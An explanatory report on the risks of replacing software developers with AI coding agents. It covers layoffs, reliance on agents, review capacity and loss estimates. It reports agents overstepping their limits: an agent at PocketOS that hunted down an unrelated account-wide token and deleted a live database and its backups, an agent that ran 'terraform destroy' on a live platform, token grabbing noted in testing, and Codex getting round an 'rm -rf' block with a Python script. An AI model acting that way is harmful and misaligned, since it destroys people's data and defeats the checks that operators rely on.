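# Operational and financial risks of relying on AI to replace software developers

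## How engineering teams come to depend on AI

For most of the history of software development, people did all the work of designing, writing, testing, releasing and repairing programs. Since 2025, many firms have handed a growing part of this work to AI coding agents, which are AI models that can read a codebase (all the source code behind a product), edit files, run commands and call outside services to complete a task with little human input. Some of these firms have also cut engineering staff or stopped hiring because they expect agents to do the work.

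Replacing software developers with AI carries operational risks, such as outages, lost data and security breaches. The financial risks are the cost of those failures and the chance that the expected savings never arrive. The severity of these risks depends largely on what the firm could still do without the AI. A bank that has let half its developers go would probably find it harder to manage without AI than a bank whose developers use it to type faster.

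### One change, from request to release

Customers of an online shop may want to correct a delivery address after they have ordered. In a team of human developers, a product manager writes down the request and a developer picks it up. The developer writes the new code in a private copy of the codebase and runs tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared codebase. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal and approves it or sends it back. A good reviewer might notice that the code lets a customer change the address after the parcel has left the warehouse.

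After the merge, the team installs the new version on staging, a test copy of the live system. If it works there, they release it to production, the live systems and data that customers use. The release software needs an access token, a digital key that lets a program act on a service. Each token has a scope, the set of actions it permits, so a token may let a program read order records but not delete them. Sometimes the release causes an incident, an unplanned failure that disrupts the service, loses data or breaches security. The team usually responds first with a rollback, which restores an earlier working version of the code but not necessarily any data that the new code erased.

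Someone can ask an AI coding agent for a software change in a sentence or two. The agent searches the codebase, edits the files, writes and runs tests, reads the error messages, tries again until the tests pass, and opens the pull request. A person may review it, or another AI model may review it first. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In June 2026, the cloud provider AWS extended its DevOps agent to review and test code before release, and it tells developers that they can leave the agent running over a weekend, as Channel Dive (2026) reported.

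An agent that holds access tokens can also act directly on staging or production systems. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can require it to ask permission before certain actions, but *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some coders prefer to let it proceed without asking, partly to save time.

### Three degrees of dependence

The steps are the same in both versions. Firms differ in how many steps people still perform and in whether they employ enough people to take the rest back from AI.

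Teams depend least on AI when it only assists, suggesting code that a developer accepts, corrects or ignores. Anthropic's staff worked this way with early chatbots, copying short snippets into their text editors. If the AI becomes unavailable, developers write the snippets themselves and work slows a little.

Under delegation, AI does whole tasks and a person approves the results. Developers spend the day describing tasks and checking the work. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that even technically skilled colleagues were moving into a "review role". Spotify co-CEO Gustav Söderström said in February 2026 that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December. A firm at this stage still employs people who could do the work by hand, but without AI it would deliver much less and have to choose which projects to drop.

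Substitution begins when AI does work that the firm no longer has enough staff to do, even if people still approve every pull request. If the model becomes unavailable, gets worse or doubles in price, the firm has too few developers to take over the work.

Companies can replace developers with AI through layoffs or, less noticeably, by growing with fewer hires than they would otherwise need. *Big Tech is laying off developers* (Collie, 2026) describes how P3 Adaptive, Collie's 50-person consulting firm, hired its first full-stack developer (one who builds both the parts of a program that users see and the parts they don't) in January 2026 and a second in April. A three-person engineering team had never made financial sense for the firm, but hiring one developer who could do the work of three with AI made sense. Although nobody lost a job, by Collie's arithmetic about two thirds of the new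 capacity comes from the AI, and clients will come to rely on all of it.

### What the adoption figures measure

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a company's own AI use. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure is the share of lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

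Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, a figure that Collie repeats. It is hard to compare with Anthropic's figure because "new code" could mean lines that a model suggested, lines that a developer accepted or lines that the company merged. On GitHub, where much of the world's software is built, developers and their tools made roughly one billion commits (saved changes) in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week. These commit counts measure the volume of activity, regardless of whether people or AI wrote the code.

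The share of merged code that AI writes is a poor measure of its share of engineering work. An agent can produce a thousand lines of routine tests in minutes, while an engineer may spend two days finding the one line that crashes a server. Deciding what to build, choosing a design, and working out why payments have stopped also produce little code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also reports that Claude still lags well behind people in judging which goals to pursue.

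Anthropic sells Claude, and its staff know the model unusually well, so its share is a poor guide to an insurer with code built up over thirty years. None of these percentages shows which degree of dependence a firm has reached, because judging that requires knowing which developers still work there.

### The job cuts of 2026

The usual source for figures on AI-related layoffs in the United States is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, which employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), a tracker of company announcements, reproduces the AI figures for March to June. The running total to July comes from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The November figures come from a Chinese financial news summary, CFi.CN's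 *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Subtracting one running total from another gives the rows for July and for August to October.

| Period in 2026 | US job cuts that employers attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 15,341 | 25% | Founder Reports |
| April | 21,490 | 26% | Founder Reports |
| May | 38,579 | 40% | Founder Reports |
| June | 14,029 | 31% | Founder Reports |
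| July | 10,970 | 33% | By subtraction |
| August to October | 8,688 | 6% | By subtraction |
| November | 20,992 | 28% | CFi.CN |

Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI from January to November 2026, 21% of all the cuts they announced. Total announced cuts fell by 41% from the same months of 2025, to 692,510, but cuts in the technology sector rose by 16%, to 178,450 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

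These counts cover every occupation, not just software developers. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) noted that the employers citing AI in November included consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies. The counts also rely on the reasons employers give, which may not be the real ones. Founder Reports cites a finding that nearly six in ten companies admit to presenting layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven when the real reason is financial. The swings in the table suggest a few large announcements more than a steady transfer of work from people to machines. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labor data do not show AI replacing workers en masse.

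Oracle's workforce fell from about 162,000 to 141,000 in the year to 31 May 2026. In its annual filing, the company named the adoption of AI across its operations as one cause, but it also listed management and product changes, performance issues and shifts in strategy, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI driven transition* (2026). Verdict's *Oracle slashes 21000 jobs* reported that Oracle still employed 43,000 people in research and development at the end of that year. Meta began cutting 8,000 jobs on 20 May and cancelled 6,000 open positions; managers and software engineers were most affected, according to Channel Dive. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, came closest of the three companies to announcing that it aimed to replace staff with AI. On 5 May it said it would cut about 700 people, 14% of its staff, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong,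 described plans to try "one-person teams" in which a single employee manages AI agents.

### Cuts that pay for AI

A company that cuts jobs "because of AI" may have software that now does the work, or, as Founder Reports points out, it may want the payroll money for computing. Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in the year it shed 21,000 people, and its free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) was minus $23.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026). Meta told investors to expect capital spending of $115 billion to $145 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, argued in its April *Challenger Report* (2026) that the money for these roles is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs.

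The argument is persuasive about motive, but payroll cuts can cover only a small part of Meta's planned capital spending. If each of the company's 8,000 departing employees cost it $400,000 a year, it would save $3.2 billion, less than 3% of the low end of that planned spending.

A firm that lays off developers can come to depend on AI whatever its reason for the layoffs. If AI had already taken over their work, the firm now relies on AI to do it. If the firm simply wanted to save money, the work has either stopped or fallen to the remaining staff, who will rely more on agents to keep up. The second case is arguably more dangerous because nobody has first checked that the agents can do the job.

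### Engineers' share of hiring

Hiring data do not suggest that engineering is a vanishing profession. The *State of Talent Report* (2026) from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, examined 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Engineers made up 55% of their hiring, up from 46% in 2019, because hiring for other jobs fell faster. Total hiring has fallen by about 25% since 2019, while hiring of engineers has fallen by 11%, of designers by 48% and of product managers by 39%.

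According to CTech, SignalFire used updates to LinkedIn profiles to infer hiring but not to measure layoffs, so a company could raise engineers' share of its hiring and dismiss thousands of engineers in the same year. The evidence on which employees are laid off is mixed. Engineers were among the hardest hit at Meta, but at the payments company Block, which cut about 4,000 people in February, they made up under 30% of those dismissed, less than their share of the workforce. Job openings give some support to the more hopeful reading. At top-paying technology companies, openings for software engineers have risen steadily since March 2023, according to The Pixel Pioneers' *State of the software engineering job market in 2026* (2026).

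The losses fall mainly on beginners. Entry-level hiring at the 12 companies is down roughly 65% from 2019. Collie cites Stanford research that found employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% from late 2022. He expects total developer employment to recover, and perhaps pass its old peak, as small firms like his start building their own software. The rebound he describes would consist largely of single developers doing the work of several.

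### Why substitution is hard to reverse

A firm can stop using AI for assistance by cancelling a subscription, and it can stop delegating work to AI by accepting slower delivery. To stop substituting AI for developers, it has to rebuild a workforce, and several of the changes that made substitution possible make rebuilding harder.

One reason teams come to depend on AI is that agents let a small team own more software than it could have written. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's systems, work that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. To replace the agents, a firm used to that much output would need far more developers than it had laid off. The new hires would also have to learn code that none of their colleagues wrote, and those colleagues may be out of practice.

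Oracle paid $1.84 billion in severance and other restructuring costs in fiscal 2026, up from $374 million the year before, and a company that reversed its cuts would have to pay again to recruit. Engineering managers at the large companies in SignalFire's data now supervise about 12 engineers each, 14% more than in 2019. A single engineer can be responsible for a whole product, and if that engineer leaves or falls ill, there may be nobody else who knows it.

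Firms that replace workers with AI can reverse the decision, at least in other kinds of work. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025, as customer satisfaction fell, it began to rehire, and its chief executive admitted that the company "went too far". Experienced engineers are probably harder to replace at short notice, since each must learn the codebase. A firm can still hire them from other firms, but this does not increase the total supply if the industry has stopped training beginners. SignalFire expects a shortage of senior people to appear in five to ten years.

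## How one wrong action by an AI agent becomes a large loss

An AI coding agent with access to production systems can do serious damage in seconds, even at a firm that has dismissed no one. In April 2026 this happened to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the steps on X the day after the incident, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI code editor, to run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. A developer could have asked a colleague for the right ones, but the agent tried to fix the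 problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk rented from PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

The agent needed an access token to delete anything on Railway, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach the service. The token also permitted every other operation on the company's Railway account, including deleting volumes, which Crane says he did not know.

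The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service commands. Railway's system accepted the token and, without requiring confirmation, deleted the volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

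On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had recently joined PocketOS had no account in the restored database, but the payment processor Stripe was still billing them.

Railway's account matches Crane's on the sequence of events but not on how tokens work. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could choose a token for the whole account, one workspace or one project, and could confine a project token to staging. PocketOS had a token for the whole account, the kind Abdelwahab concedes Railway made easiest to create. A token confined to staging should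 not have worked on the live volume. But these scopes limit where a program can act and do little to limit what it can do there, so Crane's complaint that he could not create a token for domains alone appears valid.

Railway's dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer had made a mistake, but the older API route that the agent used deleted them immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Railway extended the window to the API after the PocketOS deletion.

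PocketOS had also given the agent written rules. When Crane asked it why it had deleted the volume, its reply quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, which records changes to code, unless the user asks for them. The agent had used a web request instead of git, so the deletion broke the spirit of that rule but arguably not its wording. The reply also said the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Several news outlets called the reply a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautioned that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

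### How long the outage lasted and what came back

Published accounts disagree about the date, the length of the outage and the amount of data that Railway recovered. The date is the easiest to settle. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and both Live Science and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry give 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), published by ABC News, implies Saturday by calling Sunday the day after the incident, probably because Leib counted from Crane's post.

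The complete outage at PocketOS lasted at most about 30 hours, but recent data stayed missing for about two days. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports both the two-day gap and a 30-hour outage, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also reports a 30-hour outage. Crane's figure of "30+ hours", however, was how long he had waited to learn whether Railway could recover the data. By the time he posted, he had restored the old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records.

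Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said publicly that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact, which Leib places on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement with the date 27 April, a Monday. A difference in time zones would explain the discrepancy, since The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* puts the recovery on Sunday evening. The agent deleted the data in nine seconds, but getting them back took two days. Railway told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the ticket.

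Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete, but The Deep Dive reports that a three-month gap remained. Two other pessimistic accounts, heise online's *AI agent deletes data* and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), describe the situation before the recovery. Chandler, writing a week after the recovery, reports both the old backup and Railway's restoration without reconciling them. The recovery was most likely full or nearly full, because Railway and the customer, who had already called his lawyers, both announced that the data were back. PocketOS may still have had to merge in the bookings its customers made on the old copy over the weekend.

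The data survived because Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Crane could not see them. Abdelwahab says the old API route had made the backups look unavailable.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Two months earlier, an agent had deleted another live system while its owner watched. Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online course community DataTalks.Club, described this in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists the infrastructure it manages in a state file.

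Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it over the current state file, which now listed the live course platform. The agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, saying this would be simpler than removing the duplicates one by one, and Grigorev let it go ahead.

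The command deleted the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get technical help, he had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests. He did not blame Claude, but said he would never have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run the command if he had been working by hand. Nolan traced the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the command could delete the live platform because the state file had been swapped.

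The table separates the agents' actions from the choices and systems around them, using the accounts of Crane, Abdelwahab and Grigorev.

| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Searched for another token and deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete | Replaced the state file, then proposed and ran the command that deleted everything |
| What a person did | Left an account-wide token in a file the agent could read | Combined two projects, turned off permission requests and accepted the command |
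| What the setup allowed | One request could delete live data with no confirmation or delay | One command could delete the live platform, which had no deletion protection |
| What happened to the backups | Those on the volume vanished; Railway's offsite copy survived | Those in the account vanished; AWS's hidden copy survived |

The agent bears more of the blame at PocketOS than in Grigorev's case. Grigorev asked for a deletion and then accepted a command that went too far, while Crane had not asked for a deletion at all. Crane blames Railway more than Cursor, and Computing reports that many users on X pointed to Crane's own choices.

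Both owners got their data back from a copy they had not planned to rely on. The OECD's entry on PocketOS and its entry on Grigorev, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, record the losses but omit the recoveries, so damage totals based on such incident databases will be too high. Other owners have recovered less. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, a newer model, destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

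### Calculating the expected loss

A firm can estimate what an agent's mistakes will cost by multiplying four numbers:

**expected daily loss = actions per day × chance that an action is harmful × share not stopped × loss per harmful action**

An action here is one step that changes something, such as editing a file or running a command. The share not stopped is the fraction of harmful actions that get past every permission, check and reviewer. The last number is the average loss from each harmful action that gets through.

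The example below compares an agent with a person who makes mistakes at the same rate. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 2,000 | 50 |
| Chance that an action is harmful | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmful actions | One every 5 days | One every 200 days |
| Share not stopped | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful actions that get through | One every 100 days | One every 4,000 days |
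| Average loss from each | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected daily loss | $200 | $5 |

Over a year, the agent's mistakes cost $73,000 and the person's about $1,800. To reduce the agent's losses to the person's level, the firm's checks would have to stop 99.875% of its harmful actions instead of 95%.

This comparison is unfair to the agent in one respect, because the agent also takes more actions. Each action carries an expected loss of 10 cents, whoever takes it. If one agent replaced 40 people and took the same actions they used to take, the firm's expected loss would not change. It would rise if the firm used the agent to do more than those 40 people did, if the agent took many small steps where a person would take one, or if the remaining staff checked a smaller share of actions.

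People can stop less of the damage when an agent acts quickly. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Someone watching the screen would have had less than two minutes to understand what was happening and interrupt it. At PocketOS, nothing stood between the request and the deletion, so none of the deletion was stopped once the agent had sent the request.

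Averages can also hide rare, large losses. Suppose that 99 out of 100 harmful actions that get through cost almost nothing and the hundredth costs $2 million. The average is still about $20,000, but a firm with one agent would expect a $2 million loss only once in 27 years and could easily conclude its setup was safe. A firm with 50 such agents should expect one about every 200 days.

The largest possible loss depends on what the agent can access. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

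The chance that an action is harmful is the hardest number in the formula to find. Crane and Grigorev each published an account of one disaster, and neither counted the thousands of actions that agents had completed for them without trouble. Their accounts show how a loss happens and how large it can be, but not how often an action causes one.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated systems caused very large, fast losses before AI coding agents existed. Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

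Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July its staff installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The missed server still held old code, called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that signalled to Power Peg that an order was filled, and nobody retested the code.

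The new software reused an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened, orders with this setting reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which kept buying and selling because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, almost 19,000 for each order. Knight was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

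Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old code on those servers too and increased the losses.

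Knight's systems had mixed up testing and live trading before. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could make similar errors. After the 2012 failure it paid a $12 million penalty (SEC press release, 2013), much less than it had lost in trading.

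The SEC concluded that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". PocketOS fits that description, although its losses were far smaller. Knight also shows a limit of the expected-loss formula. Its four million trades all followed from one missed server, rather than being separate mistakes that each had a small chance of happening. A firm that treats repeated actions as independent will therefore underestimate how many can go wrong at once.

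### Routes that nobody scripted

Knight's router followed its code, so an engineer who had read the old code and inspected the eighth server could have predicted what it would do. At PocketOS there was no such script to inspect. When a credential failed, the agent searched unrelated files for a token and deleted a volume. Nobody had written instructions for those steps, which the agent put together itself while trying to finish its task.

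Anthropic had seen related behaviour before the PocketOS deletion. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though not enough to affect its decision to deploy the model. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another Anthropic report on "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. In one test, the model used a GitHub access token that was not its own, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic judged the model well aligned overall, with a misbehaviour rate similar to that of the previous version. Behaviour that was rare in testing could still destroy a firm's database if the firm keeps tokens with broad permissions in files the agent can read.

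Grigorev gave Rootly a second-hand example of the same behavior. Someone had blocked OpenAI's Codex agent from using `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files and folders, so Codex wrote a short Python program that deleted the files instead. If the story is accurate, blocking specific commands offers little protection, because an agent can get the same result in a way that isn't blocked. Grigorev concludes that an agent should have no access to a production database.

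Abdelwahab argues that after a mistake, a person stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. Knight's engineers are a counterexample, since they spread the fault to seven more servers while trying to repair it. Abdelwahab also has a reason to stress the agent's part, because his employer ran the system that deleted the data. He is more convincing when he argues that someone who types a command to delete a volume usually knows why, whereas an agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which can drift far from the request.

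The ability to improvise is also much of what firms pay for. An agent that stopped at every mismatched credential would need constant supervision. Crane told Leib that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would keep using it daily, and Grigorev says that the tools save him too much time to give up. But improvisation makes the chance of harm hard to estimate, because a firm cannot list everything an agent might do. The firm can still check which tokens the agent could find and what each one permits. At PocketOS, those tokens included one that Crane had created to manage web addresses and had never meant the agent to use.

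## Why human review falls behind AI-written code

The agent at PocketOS acted directly on a live service, so no reviewer had a chance to stop it. Most agent-written code goes through pull requests before it reaches production. Reviewers can catch harmful changes there, but only if they have time to read the code and know the system well enough to see what is wrong.

### What a reviewer needs to know

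A reviewer checking the online shop's new code for correcting delivery addresses may find a bug, such as a form that rejects valid postcodes. The reviewer may also ask for another test, or warn that the warehouse prints its labels from the record that the code changes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects by type of feedback. More than 95% of AI agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements to the code. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked what a change was for, discussed tests and explained the system to one another.

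A reviewer's knowledge of the system matters most when the code looks fine. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Nolan that an AI assistant had written code that seemed valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems. He said the code might have passed a quick review and would have crashed the live database.

Developers often say that AI-written code is harder to review than a colleague's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed blog posts and Reddit threads and found two recurring explanations. Developers said that the code's polish makes reviewers less wary, and that no human author worked out the reasons for the code, so the reviewer has to reconstruct them. The study collected these opinions but did not test them.

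### A day's review in numbers

Suppose a firm has ten reviewers who each spend two hours a day on review and read 400 lines an hour. Together they can read 10 × 2 × 400 = 8,000 lines a day. If the developers write 5,000 lines a day, the reviewers can read everything and have time left for a second look. The firm then adopts agents, and output rises to 16,000 lines a day. The numbers are illustrative.

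| | Lines written per day | Lines reviewers can read | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 5,000 | 8,000 | 100% |
| With agents | 16,000 | 8,000 | 50% |
| With agents and half the reviewers | 16,000 | 4,000 | 25% |

Ten reviewers working at their normal speed and hours would read only half the code. To read all of it, they would have to double their speed to 800 lines an hour or review for four hours a day, which would leave less time for other work. If the firm has dismissed five of them, the other five would have to review for eight hours a day at normal speed.

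A lack of specialist knowledge can limit review more than a lack of time. If only two of the ten reviewers understand the payment system, the firm can properly review 1,600 lines of payment code a day, however much time the other eight have.

Line count is a crude measure of review work, since a thousand lines of routine tests need less attention than ten lines that move money. A team could review the riskiest 8,000 lines and leave the rest unread with little risk, but somebody would have to judge which changes are risky before anyone has read them. Even a small change can be dangerous. Knight Capital's losses began after a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work.

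### How many agent-written changes people review

Open-source projects publish their code and review discussions, so researchers can count how often people comment on agents' work. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of such requests on GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the 12,975 that received a review, 59% had comments only from AI agents, 10% only from people, and 31% from both. The paper's text gives 40.34% for this last group, but its table and counts (4,034 of 12,975) give 31.09%.

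The data also include human-written pull requests from some of those projects, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the counts recalculated as shares of all pull requests, including those with no review.

| Who commented | All agent-written | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
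| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. The 61% therefore reflects which projects use agents as much as how people treat agents' code. However, about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

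Duma and colleagues also had to count a pull request as unreviewed if someone read and approved it without leaving a comment, so their figures probably overstate how much code nobody looked at. Agarwal and colleagues used another dataset, counted only merged pull requests and got a much more favourable result. The share of agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed was over 50% in mid-2025, but by early 2026 it had fallen towards the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues warn that different reasonable choices of method can reverse such findings. One such choice is whether to count the developer who gave the agent its task as a reviewer or as the author checking their own work.

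Zhong and colleagues found that when human reviewers discussed AI-written code, they went through 11.8% more rounds of comments than they did for human-written code. If the additional rounds take more time, a reviewer who could previously handle 400 lines an hour will now handle fewer.

### Habit and distrust

Reviewers may also read less carefully as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience.

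Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains this. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the size of the pull requests hardly changed. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents received updates in 2025, and their code may have improved. Reviewers who find less wrong with a change approve it more often and have less to write, so better code would produce the same two trends. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and concede that they cannot rule this out.

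*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Almost 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If part of a change remained uncertain and they had no time to verify it, 44% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19% for a human-written one. For human-written code, 41% said that tests of the risky behaviour usually convinced them to approve, compared with 24% for AI-written code. For AI-written code, more than half relied instead on working through the critical cases themselves.

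Reviewers' accounts and the measurements by Yu and colleagues may both be accurate. A developer can distrust agents and still approve their work faster when 30 pull requests are waiting. Careful review also takes more time. If the ten reviewers in the example slowed from 400 to 300 lines an hour to check AI-written code properly, they could read only 6,000 of the 16,000 lines.

Approval is weak evidence of quality. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, in its sample, projects merged 73.5% of AI agents' refactorings (changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does). Many of the merged changes triggered new warnings from code-checking tools, and some triggered security warnings that nobody visibly discussed. Rejection is also hard to interpret. In a sample of 717 agent-written pull requests, *Why Are Agentic Pull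 Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes only 35.7% of rejections to a clear failure by the agent, and a third of rejections had no visible reason.

### Who does the extra work

An agent saves time for the person who asks for a change, but someone else usually has to check it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same 239 survey responses, reports that 78% of practitioners said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Submitters can leave reviewers to work out what a change is for, test it and decide who will maintain it. About 65% of respondents said they put off or skip AI-written pull requests with vague descriptions, and 42% want evidence, before they start reading, that a known person will maintain the code.

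The respondents were also reluctant to accept changes just because the automated checks had passed. About half (52%) would probably accept a refactoring by a person without further explanation, compared with 20% for one by an AI. The survey always asked about AI second and mentioned a human explanation in those questions, so the true gap may be smaller.

Much of this work falls to senior staff. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of juniors. Senior developers are also the most likely to know the payment system, so a firm that cuts their posts loses both reviewing time and the knowledge needed to review well.

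### What carries over from open source to firms

Most of these counts come from public projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers and can ignore code from strangers. An employer can require an approval before any merge and discipline people who skip it. The share of unreviewed pull requests in public GitHub projects is therefore a poor estimate of the share at a company such as a bank.

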